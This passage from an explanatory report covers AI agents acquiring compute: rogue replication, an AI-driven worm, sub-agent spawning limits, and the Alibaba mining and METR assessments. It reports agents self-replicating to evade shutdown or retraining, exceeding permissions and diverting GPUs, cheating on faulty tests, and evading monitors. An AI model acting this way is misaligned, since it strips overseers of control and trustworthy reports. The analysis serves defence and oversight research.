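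Developers have nevertheless given autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy once required stronger safeguards for any model capable of it. A 2024 revision made it only a "checkpoint", and the 2026 version removed it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer affects whether a model can be released.

One objection to the threat model is cost. The most capable models need far more hardware than a 27-billion-parameter model. A model with ten trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need about 20 servers with eight H100 GPUs each. At the H100 prices in the Palisade study (roughly $2.50 to $4 an hour per GPU), these would cost between $290,000 and $460,000 a month. The agents would also compete with legitimate AI services, which should push the price of the agents' work down towards the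 cost of the compute.

The cost per agent would be much lower, though, because a single set of servers can run many agents. And agents that steal compute don't have to compete on price. The thief who used METR's key, for instance, got usage of a hosted model worth more than the monthly rent in this example.

Critics also argue that rogue agents would be easy to detect and would leave more evidence as they multiplied. They would have to move large files, use GPUs heavily and pay somebody for them, and police could follow the payments. Speed might help the agents at first. In the Palisade tests, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. Many GPUs are also untracked, including those in gaming computers, and agents could divide into separate groups so that finding one would not expose the others. These points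 are more convincing about survival than about growth, because authorities could probably keep rogue agents away from most of the world's GPUs and still fail to find the last few agents.

The agents would also need model weights. Developers guard those of their best models, but an agent can use an open model, as Claude did in the Palisade test, and the UK AI Security Institute estimates that open models are only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Agents running on open weights would still face defenders with better models. To keep up, the agents would have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies do, with a small fraction of those companies' computing power. For this reason, some critics worry more about a misaligned model that has legitimate access to an AI company's systems. That seems the more serious danger for models of roughly human ability, although a model with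 that access would also be well placed to start copies elsewhere.

### A worm that runs on other people's machines

A June 2026 study, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, bears directly on the cost objection. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a computer worm (malicious software that spreads by copying itself from one machine to another) that used an open model to choose its approach to each machine. When the worm took over a machine with a suitable GPU, it ran the model there, and copies on weaker machines sent their requests to that GPU. The attacker therefore paid nothing extra for each new machine.

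The researchers released the worm on an isolated network of 33 machines with common security weaknesses, in 15 runs of seven days each. On average it copied itself to 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network. In the longest chains it reached a seventh generation of copies. The worm used no AI company's service, so no AI company could have stopped it by suspending an account.

How the experiment was contained matters to operators as much as its result. The worm was built to take full control of machines, so it might have been able to turn off any firewall running on them. Guan and colleagues instead enforced the network limits through the hypervisor, the software that creates and runs virtual machines. Controlling a virtual machine doesn't normally give a program control of the hypervisor beneath it. As with a spending cap, the limit has to be enforced by something the agent can't change. A hypervisor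 can have flaws, but an agent would need to find one before it could change the network limits.

### What the tests leave out

No agent in these experiments earned money, passed a real provider's identity checks and rented a server to run a copy of itself. In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues supplied accounts for most tasks because their agents often failed to open them. RepliBench includes only simplified identity checks, and the UK AI Security Institute cautions that success on the benchmark's tasks doesn't guarantee success on the real equivalents. The Palisade agents and the worm took over machines that the researchers had prepared, so they didn't have to convince a provider to rent them a server.

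Real identity checks could stop many agents, but not necessarily one acting for a genuine customer. An agent that opens an account through Cloudflare and Stripe's protocol, for instance, doesn't have to deceive anyone about who its user is.

The success rates in the Palisade test are too high as a guide to the real world, because each server had one simple weakness and no intrusion detection, and the prompt told the agent which server to attack. Air and colleagues think that finding vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs would probably be the main obstacle in practice. The worm's design may instead make its results too low, because its creators deliberately gave it no means of hiding its activity. A stealthier worm might survive longer on a defended network, but this experiment can't show how much longer.

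The UK AI Security Institute reported no evidence that models released up to October 2025 had attempted to replicate spontaneously. Other researchers have seen attempts in situations designed to provoke them. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents suggesting that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. In the 2025 Fudan study, Pan and colleagues describe cases in which an agent working on an unrelated task discovered that people intended to shut it down and successfully copied itself without being explicitly told to.

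Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models in a setting closer to ordinary cloud work. They gave the models access to a Kubernetes cluster and put them under operational pressure, and more than half tried to replicate. This result is hard to interpret because starting more copies of a program is also a normal way to handle a heavy workload. An agent might do it just to finish its task, with no aim of surviving or escaping.

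The same motive could lead an agent to take over a machine without copying itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's agent took over a container while its model stayed on OpenAI's hardware. A test that counts only working copies of a model would have recorded the takeover as a failure.

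## How agents start sub-agents, and how spawning is limited

An agent can start other agents without copying its weights or breaking into a server. Most coding agents now have a tool for starting a sub-agent, which runs on the same provider's hardware as its parent and often uses the same model. The operator has usually allowed this in advance. Settings in the harness are mostly what limit the number of sub-agents, and they differ a good deal between products.

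### From an undocumented feature to a default

In June 2025, a blogger who could find no official documentation on sub-agents worked out their behaviour by experiment. *Claude Code: Subagent Deep Dive* (2025) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to explore a codebase with four parallel tasks. Each task seemed to be a lightweight copy of Claude Code with its own context window, the text a model can take into account at once. By March 2026, Willison could link to sub-agent documentation for several coding agents and described the pattern as widely supported.

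Agents have also gained more control over when to delegate. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Subagents* said that Codex, the company's coding agent, would start sub-agents only if users explicitly asked. By September, according to OpenAI, Codex would also delegate when a project's instruction files called for it. ChatGPT Work, which runs agents on OpenAI's own machines, could delegate without being asked at its highest setting, Ultra. Claude Code now delegates whenever a task matches the description of an available sub-agent.

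Sub-agents are useful mainly because they keep the parent's context short. A model rereads its context at every step, and providers charge for the tokens (word fragments) it processes. Suppose a log search produces 50,000 tokens and the agent then works for another 40 steps. If the logs stay in its context, the model processes 2 million tokens of old logs, although providers usually charge less for cached text. If a sub-agent does the search and returns a 1,000-token summary, the parent processes 40,000 tokens of summary instead, plus whatever the sub-agent used.

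Parallel work tends to raise costs, because five sub-agents that each read the same 50,000 tokens of code process 250,000 tokens in total. OpenAI warns that sub-agents use more tokens than a comparable single-agent run. Anthropic suggests giving simple tasks to a cheaper model, which lowers the price per token but not the number of tokens used.

### One spawn, step by step

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to repair a payment page, and the agent decides to have a sub-agent search the error logs. It calls a tool named Agent, giving the type of sub-agent and a message describing the task. Claude Code rejects the call if too many sub-agents are already running or if the user has forbidden that type.

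The harness then creates a new context. As Anthropic explains, this normally contains the sub-agent's own standing instructions, the parent's message, the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the state of the code. It leaves out the conversation with the developer, so an instruction given there, such as "don't touch the customer database", reaches the sub-agent only if the parent repeats it. A fork avoids this problem because this kind of sub-agent starts with the parent's whole conversation.

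The child inherits most of the parent's tools and, by default, its permission mode, which determines which actions need a person's approval. A user can define a more restricted sub-agent, but the restrictions are easy to get wrong. A sub-agent without the file-editing tools can still change files if it has command-line access. If the main conversation is in a mode that approves actions automatically, the sub-agent runs in that mode even if its definition specifies a stricter one. Codex similarly reapplies the parent's current sandbox and approval choices to each new child, even if the child's own file sets different defaults.

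Starting a sub-agent doesn't usually start a new machine. In the hosted agent service that OpenAI sells to developers, the parent and its children share one set of files, and a child doesn't get a new environment. Each child therefore adds inference compute but no tool compute. However, it inherits the parent's connections to outside tools and the credentials for them. If one of those tools can create cloud servers, several children could each create a server at the same time.

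In Claude Code, a sub-agent normally works in the background. When it needs permission, the request appears in the developer's main session under the sub-agent's name. The developer can approve that one action or give an answer that lasts for the rest of the session. A lasting answer covers every agent in the session, including the main one, so a developer who wants to let one sub-agent read a log may give them all that permission.

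When the child finishes, the parent receives its final report, not the logs. Claude Code scans the report first, because it may include text from a log or web page that imitates an instruction from the user or the harness. The scan can add a warning or mark the imitation as ordinary text, but it removes nothing and doesn't determine whether the content is malicious. Any tool call the report prompts must still pass the session's normal permission checks.

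The child then stops, but Claude Code keeps its transcript for 30 days by default, and the parent can usually resume it with its full history. Shi describes each Codex child as "a persistent child thread" rather than a temporary tool call, because Codex can later restore the links between parents and children.

### Limits in current products

The table compares the defaults that Anthropic and OpenAI document for their coding agents with those in OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*. OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people run on their own computers and talk to through chat apps.

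| | Claude Code (November 2026) | Codex (June to September 2026) | OpenClaw (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels below the main agent | 3 | 1 in June; no depth setting listed in September | 5 |
| Sub-agents at once | 20 per session | 6 in June; Codex chooses the default in September | 5 active children per agent |
| Tools | The parent's, minus a short list | The parent's settings, unless the child's file changes them | The parent's policy; no spawning tools at level 5 |
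| Tokens or time | Child's use counts towards the user's ordinary limits | Optional token budget shared by all agents | Optional time limit per run |
| Approval | Child's requests appear in the main session | The same; if nobody can answer, the action fails | Inherited policy, plus a list of agents it may start |

With a maximum depth of 1, sub-agents can't start their own sub-agents. In June, OpenAI advised Codex users to keep the default depth of 1, because a higher limit could turn a broad instruction into repeated rounds of delegation. But OpenAI's developer API has no fixed limit on depth or on the total number of sub-agents. By default, only three can be active at once across the whole tree, but developers can raise that limit as high as they like.

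Turning on sub-agents in that interface also removes some oversight. Developers can no longer use the setting that caps tool calls, and messages between agents reach the developer's application encrypted, so it can identify the sender and recipient but can't read the instructions an agent gives its sub-agent.

Limiting how many sub-agents run at once slows spawning but doesn't cap the total. Claude Code allows 20 at once, with no limit on how many an agent can start during a session. If each sub-agent took ten minutes and was replaced as soon as it finished, a session could run 120 an hour, or 2,880 a day. Claude Code also doesn't check the limit when a finished sub-agent is resumed, even though the resumed sub-agent takes up a slot, and it doesn't enforce the limit at all in sessions that use a feature called ultracode.

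These counts cover only agents that start through the harness. An agent with a command line might be able to launch a separate session of the same program, with fresh limits. Takashita looked for such routes in one session of a commercial coding agent. With the spawning tools removed by name, the agent could not start other agents, but only because its command line lacked the necessary credential. The agent classified what each tool could do, so this is weak evidence about other products. Still, an operator who wants to prevent spawning should withhold the credential as well as the tools.

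### A limit on each agent and a limit on all of them

A modest limit on each agent can allow a large total. If every agent may have five children and the tree goes three levels deep, the number of agents, including the first, is:

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156

If each agent can spend up to $10, the whole tree of 156 agents can spend $1,560. Adding a fourth level raises the totals to 781 agents and $7,810. OpenClaw's defaults of five active children and five levels would permit 3,906 agents at once, although the user's computer or the model provider's rate limits would probably stop the growth long before that. OpenClaw's limit stops a single agent from starting too many children, as intended, but each child gets its own set of slots.

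Docker's *Budget* describes a shared budget for the company's own agent software, in which every sub-agent spends from the same amount as the main agent. Docker explains that if each agent had its own allowance, a run could multiply its spending just by starting more agents. With a shared budget of $10, the whole run spends about $10 whether it has one agent or 156. However, one wasteful sub-agent can use up the money and stop the other agents' work. Docker lets users add smaller budgets for particular agents, but exhausting one of those also stops the run.

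Agents can still exceed the budget, because Docker checks it between turns and lets a turn in progress finish. This hardly matters for a single agent, but 156 agents each halfway through a five-cent turn could overspend by up to $7.80. A shared budget therefore works best with a limit on how many agents run at once.

Codex gained a shared token budget in June 2026. A contributor to its code who posts as rka-oai (2026) says that Codex deducts every agent's usage from this budget as each model response completes. The model also sees reminders as the balance falls. Once the budget runs out, Codex aborts the turn of any agent that reports further usage, according to rka-oai.

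A token budget can give some tokens more weight than others. A sample configuration in *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation* (Vaughan, 2026) sets the budget at 1 million and counts each token a model writes as one and each token it reads as a tenth. A response that reads 100,000 tokens and writes 2,000 therefore uses 12,000 of the budget. Because Codex counts only completed responses, Vaughan recommends leaving room in the budget for one maximum-length response from every agent that can run at once.

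Users have to set these budgets because Docker applies none by default. Each new session starts with a full budget. The dollar limit counts only model responses that Docker can price, so a model running on the user's own hardware doesn't count toward it unless the user enters a price. The limit also excludes cloud servers that sub-agents order, so an operator who lets sub-agents use a cloud account needs a cap or quota there as well.

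### Approval rates and runaway growth

An operator could instead approve or refuse each request to start a sub-agent. Takashita treats this as a branching process, a mathematical model that Watson and Galton published in 1875 to study how families die out. Suppose every agent makes *k* requests, and the operator approves each one independently with probability *p*. Each agent then starts an average of *m* = *kp* sub-agents.

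The first agent has *m* children on average, *m*² grandchildren, *m*³ great-grandchildren and so on. If *m* is below 1, each generation is smaller than the last on average, and the expected total, including the first agent, is:

1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + … = 1/(1 − *m*)

At *m* = 1 the population still dies out eventually, but the expected total is infinite. Above 1, there is a chance that it never dies out. With five requests per agent, small changes in the approval rate make a large difference:

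| Approval rate *p* | Average children *m* | Expected total | Chance of growing forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.75 | 4 | 0% |
| 0.19 | 0.95 | 20 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | Infinite | about 45% |

An operator who refuses three out of four requests here still faces an almost even chance of unlimited growth. Even below the threshold, the total number of agents can be far from its average. At an approval rate of 0.19, the first agent gets no children about 35% of the time, yet the total has a standard deviation of roughly 78, almost four times its mean.

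Takashita's simulations matched the formula. With eight requests per agent, no population reached 100,000 when *m* was 0.9, but 21% did when it was 1.1. When *m* was 3, populations that escaped reached 100,000 in a median of 11 generations. If a generation took five minutes, the operator would have less than an hour to notice.

The result depends on the approvals being independent, as Takashita acknowledges, and in practice they often wouldn't be. An operator might approve everything in 15% of sessions, perhaps by choosing "allow for the rest of the session", and nothing in the others. The average approval rate is still 0.15, so the formula still gives an expected total of 4 agents. But in the permissive sessions every agent gets all five children, and growth never stops. A limit of three levels would reduce the expected total to about 24 agents, compared with fewer than 3 if approvals were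 independent.

Retries can also break the assumption. If agents repeat each refused request once and the operator judges it afresh, an approval rate of 0.15 becomes 1 − 0.85² = 0.2775. The average number of children rises to about 1.39, and a population that was sure to die out might now grow without limit. It therefore matters that when an agent reaches Claude Code's limit on running sub-agents, the error message includes an instruction not to try again.

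Remembering refusals has the opposite effect. If the first refusal stopped all further spawning in the tree, an approval rate of 0.25 would allow an average of one new agent every three sessions.

The model is also too pessimistic about ordinary tasks, which get smaller as agents divide them. A child told to check one file may have nothing left to delegate. In the products compared above, a request generally succeeds until it meets a fixed limit, so the limit matters more than the operator's approval rate. Takashita recommends capping the total number of agent activations. In his simulation, a cap of 4,096 kept every population below 100,000, but any cap under 100,000 would do so by definition. The recommendation is still good because a cap works without anyone having to estimate *k* or *p*.

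### Children that outlive their parent

A sub-agent may still be working after the agent that started it has finished. In an interactive Claude Code session, a sub-agent waits for any background sub-agents it started before it reports. When a program runs Claude Code without a person present, the sub-agent may finish first. Any sub-agent it started that is still running then reports to the main agent, which didn't write its instructions and may have little information about why it was started.

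A program can also keep running after the agent that started it finishes its turn. In Claude Code, the harness notifies a background sub-agent when a command it left running has finished.

A harness can find such leftovers only if it records which agent started which. OpenClaw records each child's immediate parent and the session that created it. When a user cancels an agent, OpenClaw also cancels its descendants. Resetting a conversation cancels its unfinished sub-agents too. If any of those cancellations is incomplete, OpenClaw reports a failure before it clears the conversation, so the user can look at the remaining tasks and try again.

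A child can still start as an orphan if its parent resets while OpenClaw is creating it. OpenClaw then refuses the child access to the parent's memory, which protects private data, but the child presumably still uses tokens.

Some of an agent's descendants may not have started yet when the operator looks for them. Takashita's inventory lists ten broad ways an agent could affect its surroundings, six of which left something behind after the agent's context was reset. Those six include starting another agent and scheduling a future run, but not network access, so disconnecting an idle agent from the network wouldn't cancel a run it had already scheduled.

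### Cheating in teams of agents

Limits on the number and cost of agents don't stop them from cheating at their work. Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) tested whether agents cheat more in teams, using programming problems where one of the tests that checked the code was faulty. An agent could act honestly by submitting a correct solution that failed this test or by reporting the fault. It cheated if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test, against its instructions.

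Working alone, 7% of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file that listed each teammate's code from the previous round and whether it had been accepted. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% cheated (133 of 408).

Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, not to teamwork itself. The sentence said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received the same sentence and an empty file, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated. The same risk could apply to delegation in general, because a parent writes the task message for each of its children. A parent that tells all of them "the work is done when the tests pass" could encourage the same shortcut in every one.

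A shared file like Vaid's could also spread a cheat from one agent to another. Vaid's file labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests and rejected if it didn't, so from the second round on, agents could mistake a teammate's cheat for a success and a correct solution for a failure.

Vaid's agents were teammates that could read one another's work, but a new sub-agent normally starts without seeing what other sub-agents have done. Cheats should therefore spread less easily between sub-agents, unless they share files or the parent passes one sub-agent's solution to the next. A resumed sub-agent keeps its full history, including any cheat, so a parent that catches a sub-agent cheating might do better to start a new one for the next task.

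## Diverted GPUs and the first risk assessment, December 2025 to May 2026

An agent can also use machines it already has for a purpose nobody approved. At the end of December 2025, a research team affiliated with Alibaba reported that an agent had used some of the team's GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. In May 2026, METR published an assessment of whether agents inside four leading AI companies could set up deployments there without permission. The Alibaba team described a real event but published few details. METR had unusually wide access, but it mainly assessed what agents could do.

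### The firewall alerts

The ROCK & ROLL & IFLOW & DT Joint Team describes the event in *Let It Flow* (2025), a long technical paper about an open agent model named ROME. In the team's software, ROLL trains the model, ROCK runs the sandboxes, and iFlow CLI is the harness. During reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task in a sandbox, the system scores the attempt, and ROLL adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. ROCK can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once, too many for people to watch.

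Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic probed the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a badly configured network rule or an outside attacker, but the violations kept recurring at irregular times across several runs.

The team then compared the times of the alerts with its own system and training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes (single attempts at a task) in which the agent was calling tools and running code. According to the team, the model's logs showed the agent initiating the steps that led to the traffic. The task prompts contained no instructions to take these steps, and the tasks didn't require them.

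In what the team considers the most striking case, the agent opened and used a tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud server to an outside address. Many firewalls block connections that start outside but allow those that start inside, so a tunnel like this can give an outsider a way in. The limit on outbound traffic failed. ROCK includes a program that enforces rules on this traffic for each sandbox, but the team's account of the incident doesn't explain how the connection got past it. The alert came from the cloud provider's firewall, not from the sandbox.

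### Diverted, not newly provisioned

To mine cryptocurrency, the agent diverted GPUs that the team had already provisioned. It didn't rent a server or open an account. Press coverage in March 2026 made the event sound like an escape, as in Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) was closer to the paper.

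Quotas and budgets are poor protection against diversion. Suppose a team rents 64 GPUs at $3 an hour each for a ten-day training job, and an agent diverts four of them. The team stays within its quota, and its bill stays at $192 an hour. Training on the remaining 60 takes about 7% longer, which adds 16 hours and roughly $3,100. The team would see only that the job finished late, which can happen for many reasons.

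Checking for idle machines wouldn't help either, because a GPU that is mining looks busy. The Alibaba team also describes periods when many GPUs are underused while the slowest attempts finish. An agent that mined only during those periods might not delay training at all.

It isn't clear which GPUs the agent used. If the team had attached them to the sandboxes for the agent's tasks, the agent misused tool compute it already had. If they belonged to the pool that trains and runs the model, code from a sandbox had reached machines that careful operators keep separate from sandboxes. The team's remark that mining took compute away from training suggests that the GPUs came from this pool, but the remark is brief.

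### Reinforcement learning, an intruder or a simulation

The team concluded that the behaviours were "instrumental side effects" of an agent using tools under reinforcement learning. The phrase could mean that the behaviours were only a by-product of training, or that the agent sought money or computing power because these are useful for almost any goal, an old worry in AI safety.

Either way, the team gives little evidence that reinforcement learning was the cause. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that leads to high scores, but mining wouldn't normally improve an agent's score on a programming task. The team doesn't report whether episodes with mining scored higher than the others. If training had rewarded mining, the behaviour should also have become more common as training went on, but the team saw no clear pattern over time. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out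 of its testing environment* presents the mining as a way to achieve a high score, but also says that its trigger is unclear.

The agent might not have been ROME. The team describes the incident in a section on preparing training data and says it happened while collecting trajectories, which are records of agents attempting tasks. Elsewhere in the paper, the team says it collected trajectories by running several harnesses with different models. But the account of the incident also mentions reinforcement-learning records, which fits ROME's own training better.

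An outside attacker is another possible cause. In *sfv's shortform*, a LessWrong discussion, a commenter suggests that the agent may have installed a malicious software package. The commenter points out that the tunnel would be almost useless to an agent already working inside Alibaba Cloud, but very useful to an attacker looking around for a chance to mine.

The matching times don't rule this out. An independent intruder would probably have caused some traffic while the agent was idle, but a malicious package would run when the agent installed or used it, during the kind of episode the team identified. The agent also had many chances to encounter such a package, because the team drew its programming tasks from more than 20,000 public code repositories. However, the team suspected an outside attack from the start and still blamed the agent after reading the logs.

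A later post on X, which circulated as Alibaba's own follow-up, gave a more innocent explanation. It claimed that a model investigating unusual processor use for a security audit had simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process, and that everything had stayed inside an isolated sandbox. This is hard to reconcile with the paper, in which the behaviour crossed the sandbox's boundary and included a tunnel to an outside address, but the post may describe only one of several episodes.

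Some readers suspected the team had made up the incident, partly because an AI-text detector flagged the passage about it. The detector's result is weak evidence, since researchers also use language models to write about real events.

The team relied on firewall alerts, system telemetry, training records and model logs, but its account of the incident reproduces none of them. Publishing a few of these records could largely settle the question:

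| Record | If the agent chose to mine | If a malicious package did it | If the agent simulated a miner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands and programs in one episode | The agent obtains a mining program and starts it | The agent installs a package, which then starts the miner | The agent writes an imitation miner for its investigation |
| Account receiving the money | One the agent created or supplied | One written into the package | None, or a made-up one |
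| Traffic through the tunnel | Data or commands the agent sent | Commands arriving from outside | No tunnel needed |
| Task prompt | Unrelated to mining | Unrelated to mining | A security audit |

The complete record of one mining episode would be the most useful, because it would show what started the miner. To test the claim about reinforcement learning, the team would also have to publish each mining episode's score and how often such episodes occurred throughout training.

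On current evidence, the agent's activity probably set off the traffic, but its reason is unknown. It is more certain that containment failed, because code the agent ran reached an outside address and used GPUs for something the team hadn't approved, whether the agent or a malicious package was responsible.

The team responded mainly with more training, creating tasks that contained security traps, such as malicious files in a code repository, and example solutions that avoided them. Live Science reports that the researchers also tightened ROME's restrictions. Such training might make an agent less likely to install a malicious package, but it wouldn't block the tunnel if the agent installed the package anyway.

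### METR's access to four companies

The Alibaba team noticed the mining because its traffic reached a firewall. An agent inside a large AI company might not need to send traffic outside the company's network, since that network already has huge numbers of GPUs.

METR studied this risk with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026, covers the agents the companies used internally between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. The companies also supplied non-public information about the models' abilities and how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then approved which of its non-public information METR could publish.

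Risk assessments usually cover a single model when its developer releases it. METR assessed companies instead, because an agent's chance of starting a rogue deployment also depends on its permissions and on who is monitoring it. METR asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, and how well the deployment would survive attempts to find it and shut it down.

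### Starting jobs with an employee's permissions

The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Landmark new METR report* (2026) gives the most detailed description of the agents' access to compute. Agents run by employees can usually use the employees' normal tools, including those that start cloud jobs. According to 80,000 Hours, most people who use agents at technology companies let them act without asking for approval, so an agent can do anything its user is allowed to do. The company's system for monitoring agents may also not cover some of the cloud jobs.

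An agent could therefore take roughly as much compute as its user could, set up machines to run more agents and hide them from casual oversight. At an AI company, that could be a lot of compute. A GPU job started by a coding agent might also look less odd there than at an insurance firm, because the company's researchers start such jobs all the time.

80,000 Hours estimates that an unwatched cloud setup of this kind could run about one copy of an existing frontier model, which is enough to serve many agents.

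The companies protect their model weights more carefully. Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to the weights. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule as of May 2026, and 80,000 Hours knew of none at Meta. This rule makes it harder for an agent to copy its own model, but the agent might still start a rogue deployment with an open model or one the company already hosts.

A company could also require a second person to approve large GPU jobs. This would limit agents directly, but it would delay the researchers the company bought the GPUs for. A less disruptive option would be to give each agent its own service identity, with a lower quota than its user's, so that it no longer inherits the user's full access.

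### Why an agent would want more compute

In METR's evidence, agents broke rules mainly to complete a task or to appear to have completed it. They often cheated on METR's hardest tests, and Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one programming task. Training can encourage this, because an agent that cheats undetected gets the same reward as one that succeeds honestly.

In one of the incidents, Opus 4.6 obtained inference compute that its operator hadn't approved. The task instructions told it to use GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, through an account that came with the task, but the account had run out of credit. In its reasoning, Opus 4.6 acknowledged this instruction, then noted that the scoring system checked only the output. It searched the internet for someone offering a free AI model and used that instead. A spending cap wouldn't have prevented this, because the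 model was free.

80,000 Hours considers limits like this the main reason an agent might start a rogue deployment in mid-2026. Operators usually give agents a fixed amount of compute, and an agent that finds more has a better chance of finishing its task. An operator could weaken this incentive by giving a higher score to an honest report that the credit has run out than to a result obtained with unapproved resources.

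The newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that METR collected 44 documented incidents of agents cheating or exceeding their instructions. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists their sources as public documents, private reports by the companies and METR's own tests. METR rated each incident by how far the agent knowingly overstepped its limits, which could include acquiring resources it wasn't meant to have, and by how much it tried to hide what it had done. The total doesn't show how often agents misbehave, because METR gathered known cases rather than sampling from all the work agents do.

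Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. The incidents are therefore good evidence that an agent might take extra compute to finish a hard task, but much weaker evidence that it would try to keep a deployment running after the task ended.

### Small deployments, but not robust ones

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but that the agents couldn't have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation or kept one running through a high-priority effort to shut it down.

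The difference comes from the kinds of work involved. When progress was easy to check, as when rewriting a program or making it faster, agents could complete software projects that take human experts days or weeks. Starting a cloud job is similar, because an agent can try a command, read the error and try again. Agents were noticeably worse at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. An agent can't easily learn to hide by trial and error, since its first mistake may alert someone.

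Hiding also takes continuous effort. According to 80,000 Hours, a rogue agent would have to keep its credentials working, communicate with its copies and avoid leaving suspicious traces in cloud logs, billing records and network monitoring. A deployment with a 10% chance of being noticed each day would have a 48% chance of lasting a week and only a 4% chance of lasting 30 days.

A METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic playing the part of a hostile model. The researcher could disable or fool Anthropic's monitors with modest effort, but expected a real hostile model to be caught within days or weeks.

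Agents also did badly at earning money, which they would need to do under the rogue replication threat model, where a deployment leaves the company and pays for its own servers. In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 was told to make as much money as possible with $5,000 and four days of internet access. It made nothing in any of its four runs.

METR's reassurance depends on somebody investigating a deployment or trying to shut it down, and a small deployment that raised no suspicion would face neither. Routine checks, such as listing every running job and asking its owner to confirm it, therefore matter a great deal. If an agent has started a job under an employee's identity, that employee may be the only person who can tell that nobody asked for it.

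Monitoring the agents' reasoning offered further protection. METR found that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so a monitor that read it would probably detect an agent planning a rogue deployment. The companies' monitoring systems varied in quality but had already caught a lot of harmful behaviour.

The assessment is now dated, because it studied the models the companies were using in March 2026 and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. Its finding that agents could start small deployments probably still holds, because later models are more capable and only tighter permissions or better monitoring would change the result. Its finding that agents couldn't make robust deployments may not hold for later models.

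### METR's caveats and the planned repeat

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers an improvement on some of its earlier arrangements. METR still sent them a draft a week before publication and made small changes in response to their comments. It also acknowledges several limits on its independence.

Any company could have left the project without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether another company took part and withdrew. If one did, the published results might make the industry look better than it is, because a company with embarrassing findings would have had more reason to leave.

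The companies could also remove or anonymise their non-public information. METR disclosed a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, a judgment it admits was subjective. Some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

METR depends on good relations with the companies and says this affected the project's design and some smaller decisions. It needed a fairly strong reason to contest a redaction. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried to avoid inviting comparisons between companies, so readers can learn that small rogue deployments were plausible at all four but not which company's agents had the most freedom to start unmonitored jobs. Much of the public detail concerns Anthropic because it let a METR researcher test its systems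 from the inside. This doesn't mean its controls were worse than the others'.

METR stands by its conclusions despite these limits. The omissions probably matter more for the finding that robust deployments were not possible than for the finding that small ones were. A company might have preferred to remove details of further weaknesses, but it would have had little reason to remove reassuring evidence.

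METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but no second report covering several companies appears to have come out by early December. Its later reviews covered only Anthropic, and their terms for access and publication varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic shared extensive non-public data. Anthropic could redact that data, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether any findings depended on what was removed.

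Neither review repeats the comparison of means, motive and opportunity across companies. By then METR was also examining an actual case, the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident. METR's president testified about it to the US Senate in September (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

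## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, May to July 2026

Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing took computing resources from several organisations without permission. They ran programs on Hugging Face's machines, took over a container that a customer was renting from Modal, and finally gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI had started the agents, but had not approved their use of these machines or their contact with one another.

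On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report, and two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their own findings. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concentrates on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July and how they explained it in their reasoning.

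### The sandboxes and the service they shared

The attack on Hugging Face took place during ExploitGym, a hacking test with 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known security flaw, which it must use to retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full ability, so it switched off the filters that normally block such work. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, powered about 95% of the agents in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public, powered the rest.

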